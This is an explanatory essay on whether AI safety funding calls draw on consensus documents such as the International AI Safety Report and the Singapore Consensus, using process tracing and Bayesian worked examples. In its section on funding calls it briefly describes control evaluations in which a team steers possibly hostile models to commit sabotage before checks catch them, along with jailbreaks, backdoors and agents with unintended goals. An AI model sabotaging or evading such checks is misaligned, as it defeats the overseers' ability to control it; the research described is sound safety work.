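# Whether AI alignment funding calls borrow from consensus documents or only cite them

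## What are consensus documents and funding calls, and how is each written?

A funding call is a funder's public invitation to apply for research money. In AI safety, a call usually lists the research areas the funder wants to support. A consensus document sets out what many experts agree the evidence shows, or which problems they think researchers should work on next. The two cover many of the same topics, and some calls cite a consensus document to support their lists.

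When a funding call mentions a consensus document, the funder's staff may have borrowed from it, meaning they worked from the document and would have listed different research without it. Or they may have already known what they wanted to fund and cited a respected document to make their choice look more legitimate. The finished call can look the same in both cases, so it helps to know how people write these texts before trying to distinguish borrowing from citing for legitimacy.

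AI safety is the broad term for the field. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) equates safe AI with AI that is trustworthy, reliable and secure. AI alignment is narrower. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) defines it as an AI's "propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions or values". *The Singapore Consensus* defines it as the activity of making or changing an AI so that it meets intended behaviour, goals and values, and warns that researchers use the word in ways that are not all compatible. A call for "alignment research" may therefore use the term in a slightly different sense from the consensus document it cites.

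### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report began with a summit that the UK government hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where the countries present agreed to support a scientific report on advanced AI. Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025) names the reports of the UN's climate panel as the inspiration. The UK government started the work and provided the secretariat, which is based in its AI Security Institute (UK AISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute). Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and the founder of the research institute Mila, has chaired every edition.

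The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) first appeared as an interim version in May 2024, with 75 contributing experts. The full report followed on 29 January 2025, with 96. Thirty countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, each nominated someone to its advisory panel. Both versions cover the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can handle a wide variety of tasks, and the existing technical methods for reducing those risks.

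In *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, a press release republished by the news agency AAP, Bengio describes a shorter update on risk management and technical safeguards that came out between the full editions. The second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026), covers only "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It leaves out bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright, all of which the first edition covered.

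The writers decide the final text. For the 2026 edition, a team of more than 30 people wrote the drafts, and outside specialists commented on the early ones. The advisory panel, a group of senior researchers, and representatives of companies and civil society groups then reviewed a consolidated version. The writers took up comments "where appropriate", so the governments' nominees advise but are not asked to sign. A disclaimer in the 2025 edition states that the report does not represent the views of the chair, any individual writer or adviser, or any government that supported it. Its contributors also state that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". The report is a consensus only in the loose sense that its contributors roughly agree on what the evidence is and where they disagree about it.

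The reports were meant to assess evidence, and they do not rank research. The 2025 edition still contains a fair amount about what researchers should find out. Near the front, Bengio lists six questions, in no order of importance, on which researchers broadly agree that advances "would be helpful", including how fast AI capabilities will grow, what risk thresholds make sense and how the models work internally. Later sections include "evidence gaps" for particular topics. Under privacy, for instance, the gap is a need for more research on how and when AI systems reveal sensitive information. The conclusion gives a single priority on which experts broadly agree, which is to better understand how general-purpose AI arrives at its outputs and decisions.

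Wording like this quickly becomes stronger when it is repeated. Mila's launch announcement lists three of the six questions as areas that "require urgent research attention", where the report's phrase was "would be helpful". A funder who read only the announcement could believe in good faith that the report had set a research agenda.

### The Singapore Consensus

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore Conference on AI, 2025), by contrast, is a list of research topics by design. It came out of a conference in Singapore in the spring of 2025 and explains that it was needed because the field lacked technical research areas "that are broadly agreed to be valuable". Song and colleagues describe how they wrote it.

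1. A planning committee of eight, with Bengio, Dawn Song, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark among its members, wrote a consultation draft. They built it from the International AI Safety Report and at least thirteen other lists and frameworks, including ones from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and UK AISI, which also funds research.
2. The organisers sent the draft to everyone due to attend the conference and asked for comments.
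3. On 26 April 2025 more than 100 people from 11 countries met to discuss it.
4. The drafters revised the text over several rounds, using comments that participants made in writing and in person.
5. Singapore published the result on 8 May 2025.

The text was published only twelve days after the meeting. That is little time for a document with about a hundred contributors, which suggests that the consultation draft already had most of the final structure. It is hard to tell how much the participants changed, because Song and colleagues do not mark which topics were in the draft and which were proposed later. They also describe no vote. Contributors took part as individuals, without committing their employers. Five people coordinated the writing, two of them from the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a Singapore government agency. Singapore AISI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety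 Research Priorities* (2025), a notice from the country's AI safety institute, calls the text a "living document" that remains open to further views, and it was revised in 2026.

The Consensus divides technical research into three areas.

| Area | Purpose of the research | Some of its subheadings | Matching chapter of the January 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | To measure how severe and how likely a harm is | Audit techniques and benchmarks; dangerous capability and propensity assessment; loss-of-control risk assessment | Risk identification and assessment |
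| Development | To build systems that are trustworthy from the start | Specification and validation; design and implementation; verification | Training more trustworthy models |
| Control | To watch a system after its creation and step in when needed | AI system monitoring; AI ecosystem monitoring; societal resilience research | Monitoring and intervention |

Song and colleagues state the links in the last column themselves, at the start of each area. The Consensus therefore took its main divisions from the earlier report, or at least its drafters fitted their divisions to existing ones. A funder whose call has the same three parts could have found them in either document.

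The entries under the subheadings are broad. "Scalable oversight", for example, which means methods that let less capable AI systems supervise more capable ones, gets one paragraph in the part on control. The suggested directions include better protocols for having AI systems debate each other. Song and colleagues don't rank the topics by importance or give budgets, but they do mark "areas of mutual interest", research that rival companies or countries would gain from sharing, much as competing aircraft makers share safety data. They leave out policy research.

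### What a funding call contains

Two calls from 2025 show the usual parts of a funding call. Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder now called Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million for technical AI safety research in its *Request for Proposals* (2025). UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* opened a £15 million fund on 30 July 2025, with partners including Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and the Canadian AI Safety Institute.

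A call needs a scope, which limits what the funder will consider. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* reduces the scope of the Alignment Project to two questions: how to prevent AI systems from taking actions that endanger collective security, even when the systems attempt them, and how to design systems that don't attempt them. Open Philanthropy's staff explained their scope through two situations that worry them. One is the spread of AI agents of nearly human ability that have picked up goals nobody gave them. The other is the arrival of far more capable systems, on which today's safety methods would probably fail.

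The funder lists research areas within the call's scope. Open Philanthropy lists 21 in five clusters and ranks them openly. It puts a star on the staff's eight favourites and a dagger on three areas to warn applicants that the bar will be high. The Singapore Consensus has no equivalent of the dagger.

Many calls then give example questions or projects, which can be very specific. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), the detailed guide to the 21 areas, has an entry on "control evaluations", in which two teams compete. One team builds a system of checks around AI models that may be hostile, while the other steers those models and tries to commit sabotage before the checks catch it. Applicants must describe the tasks, the checks and the attacking team. One suggested project is to test how well human auditing works as a check. In a post sharing the guide with researchers, Favaloro says it has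 about a hundred example projects.

Exclusions narrow the areas further. For jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to break its developer's rules, Open Philanthropy wants cases where the model competently pursues a forbidden goal and excludes cases where it merely makes a mistake. For backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, it treats studies that give the attacker only limited control as low priority and possibly out of scope. Consensus documents seldom need such fine distinctions, because omitting a topic from one doesn't deny anyone a grant.

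Selection criteria show applicants how reviewers will judge them. At the first stage, UK AISI's reviewers assess whether a proposal is relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team is likely to deliver. Relevance includes fit with the institute's published research priorities, and applicants must choose on the application form the priority area that their project mostly belongs to. The list of areas therefore also serves to sort applications and give reviewers something to score against. It does not settle the outcome, because each funder in the coalition may score full applications by its own criteria.

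The remaining part is the supporting references. Open Philanthropy's guide links to hundreds of papers and blog posts, many of them beside the project idea they support. UK AISI refers applicants who want more ideas to lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety. A citation of a consensus document may appear among such references or earlier, where the funder explains why the research matters.

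Some calls are much less detailed. UK AISI's Challenge Fund offers grants of £50,000 to £200,000. Applicants are asked to respond to a single "Challenge Statement" with research that fits the institute's remit, and the institute particularly welcomes work on its priority areas.

A funder's own staff usually write a call's list of research areas, with outside advice. Open Philanthropy's staff drew theirs up "in consultation with our technical advisors". They concede that it leans toward areas their grant evaluators know, and they do not present it as the objectively most important research. Favaloro calls the guide an "opinionated overview". UK AISI says its own list gives some subfields more space largely because the institute or its collaborators have worked on them. Two calls are a small sample, but both funders acknowledge that what their people already knew shaped what they wrote. A consensus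 document could still have influenced the lists, since the same staff may have read one or helped to write it.

### Who needs to know which text shaped which

Whether a funding call borrows from a consensus document or only cites it matters to applicants because it affects what they should read. The Alignment Project gave them six weeks to apply, which leaves little time for background reading. If a funder based its research areas on the Singapore Consensus, the fuller entries in that document are a good guide to what the funder had in mind, and the funder may still consider a topic that the call omits. If the funder cited the Consensus only to add authority, applicants would do better to read what the funder's staff and advisers have published.

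A donor who wants to know which research many experts favour may count the documents that list it, but those documents may not be independent. For example, interpretability, the study of how AI models work inside, is close to the single priority in the conclusion of the January 2025 report. It also has its own heading in the Consensus, and Open Philanthropy's call has a cluster of seven areas on model transparency. The first two are not independent endorsements, because the Consensus started from the report and Bengio had a leading part in both. Whether the call counts as a separate endorsement depends on what it was based on.

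Governments pay for much of this consensus work. The UK has supplied a secretariat since the interim report, and Singapore lent officials to help write the Consensus. Officials can cite funding calls that mention these documents as evidence of what the work achieved. But if the funders would have listed the same research anyway, those citations don't show that the documents affected funding, and paying for another edition would need a different justification, such as giving officials and scientists a shared vocabulary.

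## What would it mean for a consensus document to have shaped a call?

A consensus document shaped a call if the call's research areas, their wording or their emphasis would have been different without it. Because of the document, the funder's staff might have added, dropped or reworded an area, or given one more or less weight, for instance by marking it as a favourite. A document that made no such difference did not shape the call, however prominently the funder cites it.

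This definition is counterfactual: it compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Philosophers often treat single causes this way. Wang (2026), in *Process Tracing and the Problem of Evaluating Causal Relationships Within a Case*, gives the usual form: C caused E if E would not have occurred without C. Wang also describes David Lewis's finer idea of influence, in which changing the details of a cause would change the details of its effect. For example, if Billy had thrown a rock at a bottle slightly later, the bottle would have shattered slightly later. Influence suits documents better than a test based only on whether the cause was present. Suppose the Singapore Consensus had split "scalable oversight" into two topics. If the funder would then have listed two areas instead of one, the document influenced the call, even if the call would have included some version of the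 area without it.

The simple test fails when either of two causes would have been enough alone. Interpretability appears in both the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus. If a funder's staff worked from both, they would still have listed interpretability if either one had not existed, so by that test, neither document shaped the call. In such cases, a better test is whether the call would still include the area if neither document existed.

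The answer can also depend on whether one imagines away only the document or the conference as well. A programme officer who attended the Singapore conference in April 2025 may have picked up an idea there and never opened the published text. To test whether the *document* shaped the call, one should imagine that the conference took place but the text did not exist. A government deciding whether to pay for another round may care more about the whole process, and would imagine away both.

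### Five explanations for a resemblance

Suppose a funder publishes a call whose research areas look much like those in a consensus document. At least five explanations are possible.

- **Borrowing.** Staff worked from the document, changed their areas because of it, and cited it.
- **Citing for legitimacy.** Staff had already chosen the areas and named the document to support them.
- **Common source.** The staff and the document's writers both drew on an earlier text, or on opinions that were already widespread among experts.
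- **Reverse flow.** The funder's own priorities went into the document before the funder issued the call.
- **Borrowing without citation.** Staff changed their areas because of the document and did not mention it.

Each leads one to expect somewhat different evidence.

| Explanation | Citations | Wording | Dates | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowing | The funder names the document, perhaps beside the areas it affected | The call repeats labels or groupings that few other texts have | Staff could read the document, or a draft, before they settled the areas | Staff need only have read it |
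| Citing for legitimacy | The funder names the document, perhaps only in the introduction | The areas keep the wording of the funder's earlier work | Staff settled the areas before they read the document | No overlap needed |
| Common source | The funder may cite the document, the earlier text, both or neither | Both texts match an earlier one at least as closely as they match each other | The source came before both | Often the same advisers or research circle |
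| Reverse flow | The document's writers may cite the funder | The document repeats the funder's older wording | The funder's priorities came before the document's draft | The funder's staff may have helped to write or review the document |
| Borrowing without citation | None | As for borrowing, unless staff paraphrased | As for borrowing | Staff need only have read it |

Unlike the other explanations, citing for legitimacy explains why a call cites a document, but not why the two are similar. Anyone who argues that a funder cited a document for show must still explain why the two lists of research areas match. If the staff chose their areas independently, the lists could match because both drew on a common source, because the document drew on the funder's priorities, or because people who work on the same problems tend to write similar lists.

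Several of these explanations can also be true of one call. The Singapore Consensus was built from several lists, including UK AISI's priorities. If the institute's staff later adopted the drafters' new wording for one of those priorities, that would be reverse flow followed by borrowing. Zaks (2017), in *Relationships Among Rivals (RAR)*, writes that mutually exclusive explanations are "exceedingly rare" in social science. Zaks reanalysed a well-known study of the Fashoda Crisis, a colonial confrontation between Britain and France, and found that the same evidence could support new and sometimes contradictory conclusions if the rival explanations could be related in other ways.

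### Four tests from process tracing

Social scientists use process tracing to judge what caused a single outcome. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, defines it as the systematic examination of diagnostic evidence, chosen and analysed in light of the investigator's questions and hypotheses. The investigator lists the possible causes, works out what evidence each would have left, and looks for it.

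A counterfactual is about something that didn't happen, so it is unclear how evidence from the one case that did happen can bear on it. Wang discusses Runhardt's argument that investigators need to compare the case with similar ones that lack the supposed cause. For a funding call, that would mean finding a similar funder whose staff never saw the consensus document. Wang replies that sufficiently similar cases are hard to find, and that other evidence is also useful because different causes tend to leave different features in the outcome. If gerrymandering affected an election, for example, we would expect one party to waste far more of its votes than the other. The corresponding features of a call are its categories, its labels, their order and their timing. Wang calls this a partial solution. It depends on background assumptions about what each cause would produce, which can be wrong.

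How much we can learn from a feature depends on two properties that *Hypotheses, Laws, and Theories* (Van Evera, 1997) calls certainty and uniqueness. A prediction is certain if the evidence must be there if the explanation is true, and unique if no other known explanation predicts it. Van Evera combines the two properties into four tests. The funding-call examples below are invented.

A **straw-in-the-wind** test provides only weak evidence. Suppose a call and a consensus document both list interpretability. Borrowing would make that match likely, but so would nearly every other explanation, since most lists of AI safety research include interpretability. The match therefore supports borrowing only slightly.

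A **hoop** test has high certainty and low uniqueness. Van Evera's example is an alibi. A suspect who was out of the state at the time of the murder can't have committed it, but being in the state does little to show guilt. A call passes the hoop test if someone involved in choosing its areas could have seen the document, or a draft of it, before the choice was final. If the staff approved their list in January and no outsider saw a draft of the document until March, they did not borrow from it. If a draft was available in time, borrowing remains possible, but so do most other explanations.

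A **smoking-gun** test has the opposite strengths. Suppose the document's drafters attributed a method to the wrong research group, no other text makes this mistake, and the call repeats it. Copying would be by far the best explanation. But the absence of a copied mistake would be only weak evidence against borrowing, because staff can borrow an idea and check the facts.

A **doubly decisive** test settles the question either way, like a security camera that films a bank robber's face. The nearest equivalent for a call would be a complete set of dated drafts with the staff's comments. These might show that someone added an area the day after reading the consensus document and gave the document as the reason, or that the final list was already in place before anyone read the document. Van Evera notes that such tests are rare, and few funders publish their drafts.

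The same clue can belong to different tests, depending on what the investigator assumes. Collier shows this with the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which someone has killed a racehorse trainer with a savage blow and one suspect is a timid man. If a timid man would never strike such a blow, the suspect fails a hoop test and is ruled out. If a timid man would just be unlikely to strike it, his timidity is a straw in the wind, which weakens the case against him without ruling him out.

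A reader who assumes that funders always cite what they use will take a missing citation as proof that no borrowing occurred, while one who allows for uncited borrowing will treat it as weak evidence. Van Evera describes a similar dispute about the Spanish-American War of 1898. Some historians argue that American leaders conspired to bring about the war so that they could seize the Philippines. Others answer that the leaders' diaries and letters contain no mention of a plot, and the first group replies that good conspirators leave no records. That reply explains why there might be no record of a plot, but it gives no reason to believe there was one. Likewise, a missing citation alone is no reason to believe that a funder borrowed without citing.

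### Likelihood ratios and a worked example

The four tests are points on a continuous scale. Bennett (2014), in *Process Tracing with Bayes*, withdraws an earlier suggestion of his own, that passing a hoop test is "necessary" for an explanation and passing a smoking-gun test "sufficient". His reason is that evidence never makes an explanation completely certain or completely impossible. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, go further and consider the classification unnecessary. They would have investigators ask directly how probable each piece of evidence is under each explanation, and then apply Bayes' rule:

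posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the probability of one explanation divided by the probability of its rival, before seeing the evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the first explanation is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. Multiplying the two gives the posterior odds, which are the odds one should assign after seeing the evidence. With several pieces of evidence, one multiplies the prior odds by a likelihood ratio for each.

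Suppose a funder publishes a call that cites a consensus document and contains an unusual category also found in that document. The two hypotheses are that the staff borrowed from the document and that they did not.

We start with prior odds of 1:3, or a 25% probability of borrowing. A fairly low prior is reasonable because both Open Philanthropy and UK AISI acknowledge how much their lists reflect what their own people already knew. We put the probability of the citation at 0.9 if staff borrowed, since staff who borrow usually say so, and at 0.6 if they didn't, since funders also like to name a respected document they haven't used. Research on why authors cite could improve both guesses. We put the probability of the unusual category at only 0.4 if staff borrowed, since they often rewrite what they borrow, and at 0.05 if they didn't, since few people would have come up with it.

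| Evidence | Probability if staff borrowed | Probability if they did not | Likelihood ratio | Odds of borrowing afterwards | Probability of borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 1:3 | 25% |
| Citation | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1:2 | 33% |
| Distinctive category | 0.4 | 0.05 | 8 | 4:1 | 80% |

The citation raises the probability of borrowing only from 25% to 33%, so anyone who had seen only the citation should still think that the funder probably didn't borrow. The category raises it much more. Although the category was less likely than the citation if the funder borrowed, it was far less likely still if the funder didn't. If the category had been missing, the ratio would have been 0.6 to 0.95 and the probability would have fallen from 33% to 24%. The category is therefore a mild smoking gun, since its presence is strong evidence of borrowing and its absence is weak evidence against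 it.

A probability of 80% leaves the invented call far from settled by Fairfield and Charman's standard. They measure evidence in decibels, a logarithmic scale borrowed from sound, so multiplying the odds by ten adds 10 decibels. They suggest treating about 30 decibels, a ratio of 1,000, as decisive. The citation and the category together have a ratio of 12, or about 11 decibels. Bennett illustrates a smoking gun with evidence that has a probability of 0.20 if an explanation is true and 0.05 if it is false, which raises the explanation's probability from 40% to 73%. Fairfield and Charman object that this is only 6 decibels, too weak to be called a smoking gun.

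The result also depends on the prior. Prior odds of 1:1 would give 92%, and prior odds of 1:9 would give 57%. Fairfield and Charman suggest running the calculation from several starting points, or reporting only the likelihood ratios and letting readers supply their own priors. Reporting only the ratios seems better for a disputed call, since people who disagree about a funder's motives are unlikely to agree on a prior.

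Bennett points out that evidence that fits an explanation can count against it if it fits a rival better. Suppose a call has three parts, on assessing risks, building safer systems, and watching them after release. That structure is consistent with borrowing from the Singapore Consensus. But if two of the parts are headed "Training more trustworthy models" and "Monitoring and intervention", which are chapter titles from the January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, it is less likely that staff worked from the Consensus.

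### Where the calculation goes wrong

Multiplying 1.5 by 8 assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent under each hypothesis. This means that once we know whether the staff borrowed, learning that they cited the document should not change the probability of the shared category. That could easily be false. For example, an adviser to the funder might also have helped write the consensus document. The adviser might recommend citing it and also propose a favourite category, which they would have proposed even if the document had never existed. The citation and the shared category would then tend to appear together without any borrowing.

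Fairfield and Charman's remedy is to judge each new piece of evidence on the assumption that the earlier pieces are already known. In the worked example, the citation and the category can appear together at most 5% of the time without borrowing, because the category itself appears no more often than that. With borrowing, they must appear together at least 30% of the time, because their separate probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 add up to 1.3, which is 0.3 more than 1. The combined ratio is therefore at least 6, and the probability of borrowing is at least 67%, however strongly the two pieces of evidence depend on each other.

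Counting the same clue twice does more harm. Suppose the call shares a second unusual category with the document, and an investigator gives it another ratio of 8, raising the odds to 32:1, or 97%. But if anyone who takes one category also takes the other, the second match adds nothing, and the probability should have stayed at 80%. Bennett's general rule is that once we know one piece of evidence, anything it wholly determines gives us no further reason to change our minds. Double counting is a danger when comparing lists, because one decision to copy a section can produce a dozen matches.

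The other weak point is the rival hypothesis, "they did not borrow", which covers several different situations, so a single probability for all of them can be badly wrong. Fairfield and Charman illustrate this with a murder in which the police find suspect A's glove at the scene. The glove strongly incriminates A if the only other suspect is a stranger, but much less so if the other suspect is A's bitter ex-spouse, who had access to A's belongings and a motive to frame A. We can't assign a definite probability to finding the glove if someone other than A did it until we specify who.

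Fairfield and Charman also found in a real case that the strength of evidence depends on the alternative explanation it is weighed against. The case was a 2005 reform in Chile that abolished a tax subsidy favouring the rich. Fairfield had argued that the right-wing opposition gave way because the president publicly tied the subsidy to inequality during an election campaign. Informants from the governing coalition said that the right had blocked the same measure several times before. Fairfield and Charman scored this testimony at 30 decibels, which is close to decisive, against the explanation that Chile's political institutions encourage consensus, because those institutions had not changed. They scored it at only 3, which is nearly worthless, against the explanation that the right's core supporters no longer had much to lose from the reform.

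In the funding example, a probability of 0.05 for the unusual category was reasonable if the staff had chosen their areas independently. It would be far too low if both the staff and the document's writers had worked from an earlier list that already contained the category. To account for this, we can split the 75% prior for "did not borrow" into 50% for independent choice and 25% for a common source. The citation's probability stays at 0.6 for both, but the category's probability becomes 0.4 under a common source, the same as under borrowing.

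| Explanation | Prior | Citation | Distinctive category | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowing | 25% | 0.9 | 0.4 | 55% |
| Independent choice | 50% | 0.6 | 0.05 | 9% |
| Common source | 25% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 36% |

Adding a common source as a possible explanation lowers the probability of borrowing from 80% to 55%, even though the evidence hasn't changed. The shared category still makes independent choice look unlikely, but it doesn't help distinguish borrowing from a common source, and the citation barely does. The Singapore Consensus drew on at least fourteen earlier texts, so for that document a common source is a serious possibility from the start.

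A similar problem comes up when a funder says it drew on a consensus document. Fairfield and Charman advise treating such testimony as "source S stated X" and asking how likely the source would be to state it under each explanation. A funder that had borrowed from the document would have little reason to hide it, but one that had cited it only for legitimacy might well call it an influence too, since that would make the citation more convincing. The statement is evidence, but taking it as true assumes that the funder borrowed, which is the question being investigated.

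Fairfield and Charman acknowledge that using numbers has drawbacks. Their full analysis of the Chilean reform is longer than the original article, which also covered three other cases, and they warn that figures can disguise vague judgments with "false precision". Bennett (2022), in *A Seminal Achievement*, reports the political scientist Macartan Humphreys's reply that the calculation makes visible the judgments an investigator had to make anyway. This is probably the main benefit for funding calls. Two people who disagree about whether a funder borrowed may find that they agree about the citation and the dates, and disagree only about whether the shared category should be assigned 0.05 or 0.4. They can then look for earlier lists that contain it.

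### Partial influence

Most calls probably borrow in part, although the example so far has treated borrowing as something a funder either did or didn't do. Staff starting a new call can usually draw on an earlier one, published priorities and their advisers' opinions. If a consensus document changes anything, it will probably change only a few of the call's areas.

Bayes' rule can account for partial influence if the hypotheses are graded. Fairfield and Charman use the example of presidents who broke their promises of protectionist policies, either to serve voters' interests or to profit from free-market reforms. They suggest five hypotheses, ranging from predominantly one motive, through an equal mixture, to predominantly the other. A similar scale for a call would run from no areas changed to nearly all of them. But someone has to define the steps, and it's hard to say what evidence would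 distinguish "a few" from "about half".

It is usually easier to judge the areas one at a time. Suppose a call has ten areas. Seven appear in the same words in the funder's previous call, two are new but appear on almost every list in the field, and the last is the unusual category from the worked example. The 80% applies only to that category. The probability that the document led the staff to add the two common areas is much lower, and for the seven old ones it is close to zero, unless the staff would have dropped or reworded some of them without it. By the counterfactual definition, the document shaped the call if it changed even one area. But "the document shaped one of the ten areas" is a much better description than "the call borrows from the document", and including how much of the money went to that area would make it better still.

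Judging a call area by area can miss some of the document's influence. If staff dropped an area because of the document, the finished list won't show it, and one can only find the omission by comparing the call with an earlier call or a draft. A change of emphasis can also be invisible if the funder doesn't rank its areas.

A consensus document can also shape only part of how a call treats a single area. The Singapore Consensus has one paragraph on scalable oversight. A funder might take the heading from it but have its own staff write the example projects, exclusions and criteria. The document would then have shaped what the area is called, and perhaps whether the call includes it, but not what applicants have to propose.

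A single citation can therefore be accurate but misleading. For example, a funder that cites a consensus document in its introduction may have taken one research area from it and be using it to support nine others its staff had already chosen.

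## What does a citation in a call show?

A citation is usually the easiest evidence to find, because the funder has published it. In the worked example, a citation of the consensus document raised the probability of borrowing from 25% to only 33%. That calculation treated all citations alike, but a document that reviewers must score proposals against matters more to a call than one cited once in the opening paragraph.

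### Five jobs a citation can do

One way to sort citations is to ask who would have had to act differently if the cited document had different contents.

| Job of the citation | Example | What would change if the document were different |
|---|---|---|
| Defining scope | A funder accepts only projects on risks covered in a named report (invented) | Which proposals are eligible |
| Supplying research areas | A funder uses a document's headings as its own list of areas (invented) | What applicants can propose |
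| Setting a selection criterion | UK AISI's reviewers judge relevance partly by fit with the institute's published research priorities | How proposals score |
| Naming an inspiration | The funders of a 2026 call on multi-agent safety name three papers that inspired it | Possibly the research areas, but readers can't tell which |
| Giving background | A funder cites a report for the claim that AI systems are becoming more capable (invented) | Probably one sentence of the introduction |

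A citation can serve more than one purpose. Harwood (2009) asked twelve computer scientists and sociologists to explain the citations in one of their own articles, and identified eleven functions. In both fields, the writers described more than one function for over half of their citations. A funder might likewise cite the Singapore Consensus both to explain why a topic matters and to point applicants to questions about it.

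A citation that does any of the first three jobs can bind applicants and reviewers. An applicant whose project falls outside the cited document loses eligibility or points, and a reviewer has to consult the document to score proposals. A binding citation is better evidence of borrowing because the funder gives up some control over what it funds. The document may include topics its staff don't want to fund or leave out ones they do. Staff who have already chosen their areas and only want a respected name can cite the document in the introduction, which doesn't limit their choices.

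We can add this to the worked example by splitting each of its two probabilities for a citation, again with invented figures. Suppose the 0.9 for staff who borrowed splits into 0.2 for a binding citation and 0.7 for one that appears only in the introduction. Staff who didn't borrow would rarely make the document binding, so their 0.6 might split into 0.04 and 0.56. The likelihood ratio is then 5 for a binding citation, which raises the probability of borrowing from 25% to 63%, and 1.25 for an introductory one, which raises it only to 29%.

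Even when a citation is binding, the funder may have chosen the document because it already matched what the staff wanted. The document then affects which projects win grants, whether or not it shaped the list of areas. When the binding document is the funder's own, as with UK AISI's priorities, the citation is not evidence of outside influence.

### What authors say about their own citations

In 1975 Michael Moravcsik and Poovanalingam Murugesan distinguished organic citations in academic papers from perfunctory ones. A citation is organic if the citing paper builds on the cited work or if readers can't follow the paper's argument without it. It is perfunctory if it mainly acknowledges that somebody else has worked on the same subject.

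Perfunctory citations can make a famous text look more influential than it was. Smith traced the influence of Vannevar Bush's 1945 essay "As We May Think" on the design of information retrieval systems and found that many documents citing it mentioned it only in passing. Smith quotes Valeria Aman and Jochen Gläser's point that a citation by itself indicates only that knowledge may have passed from one text to the other. Finding out whether it did requires reading the passage around the citation.

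That method is also biased, because authors don't always explain how a work influenced them, and an outsider who reads only the passage may dismiss an important citation as decoration. Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2022), in *How status of research papers affects the way they are read and cited*, therefore asked the citing authors. In early 2018 they emailed 63,049 corresponding authors whose papers were published in 2015, choosing references from 15 fields. They received completed surveys from 9,380 people, covering 17,154 references.

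For the main question, authors rated how much a reference had influenced the research choices in their paper, on a five-point scale. A "minor" influence affected a small part of the paper, such as a sentence or two in the discussion. A "major" one affected a core part, such as the choice of theory or method, and a "very major" one motivated the whole project. Authors rated 54% of references as minor or very minor and 17.6% as major or very major.

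Teplitskiy and colleagues found that more highly cited works were more likely to have been a major influence. The estimated probability was 6.2% for a reference with one citation, 15.6% for one with 1,000 and 20.6% for one with 10,000. So although a well-known name is useful for persuading readers, a consensus document's prominence is no reason in itself to think that a funder cited it for show. But even among references with 10,000 citations, about four in five were not a major influence.

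The survey can't supply the worked example's 0.9 and 0.6, because it covers only works that authors cited. Estimating the 0.9 would also require knowing how often authors fail to cite works that influenced them. But the survey does provide a rough check on the example's result of 33%, which lies between the share of references with at least a major influence (17.6%) and the share with at least a moderate one (46%).

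There are several reasons not to apply these percentages directly to funding calls:

- A paper may have dozens of references, while many calls have only a few. A funder may choose those few more carefully, or may choose them more for how they look.
- Authors write for journal reviewers, who can press them to add citations. A funder's staff may have to satisfy a minister, a board or several partner organisations.
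- An author can usually say why a reference is in a paper. Several people may write a call, and the person who added a citation may not have chosen the research areas.
- Teplitskiy and colleagues removed citations of authors' own work, because authors judge it much more favourably. Funders often cite themselves.

The survey also relies on self-reports, and only about 15% of the people contacted finished it. The variation it found still applies to calls, where a citation may reflect anything from an added sentence to the origin of a whole project. Only the people who wrote the call are likely to know which.

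### How officials use research

Funders resemble government departments more than authors in that they use other people's research to make decisions. Carol Weiss studied how American officials did this and helped to establish a distinction between three kinds of use. *The political use of knowledge in the policy process* (Daviter, 2015) reviews this distinction.

**Instrumental use** means that research informs a particular decision. For example, a programme officer reads the Singapore Consensus, finds a topic missing from the draft call and adds it.

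**Conceptual use** means research changes how officials understand a problem. Weiss thought this was the more common kind of use. Conaway recommends Weiss's 1977 article on the subject and quotes its claim that officials use research "less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to problems".

**Symbolic use**, which Weiss called political, means that officials use research to support a position they have already taken. Citing for legitimacy belongs here.

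Conceptual use makes introductory citations harder to dismiss. Suppose a programme officer reads the International AI Safety Report, becomes convinced that loss of control over AI is a serious risk, and works out research areas with the funder's own advisers. The report would have shaped the call, since the officer would otherwise have funded something else. But the call might show this only through one citation near the top, with no shared headings or wording. Weiss thought such effects were slow, and that decision makers might take five or ten years to respond to consistent evidence as it accumulates. A call that appears a few months after a consensus document is therefore more likely to reflect years of reading than that document alone.

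The William T. Grant Foundation's *Using Research* adds process use, in which taking part in research changes how people think, whatever the findings. An official who helped draft a consensus document might be an example, and could cite the document to represent what they learned from the discussions.

Daviter objects that scholars usually treat the political use of research as little more than cover for decisions already made. Organisations also use research to compete over who gets to handle an issue. A research council could cite the International AI Safety Report to argue that AI safety is a scientific problem and so belongs in its budget. The citation would then help explain why the council issued a call, but would reveal very little about how it chose the call's areas.

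*The Political Functions of Expert Knowledge* (Boswell, 2008) divides symbolic use into two functions. Knowledge has a *legitimising* function when an organisation uses it to show that it takes expertise seriously and deserves its role. It has a *substantiating* function when the organisation uses it to support a particular position against opponents. Despite its name, citing for legitimacy is closer to the substantiating function. A new funder that wants to look competent might be using a citation for the legitimising function, and might not care much which respected document it names.

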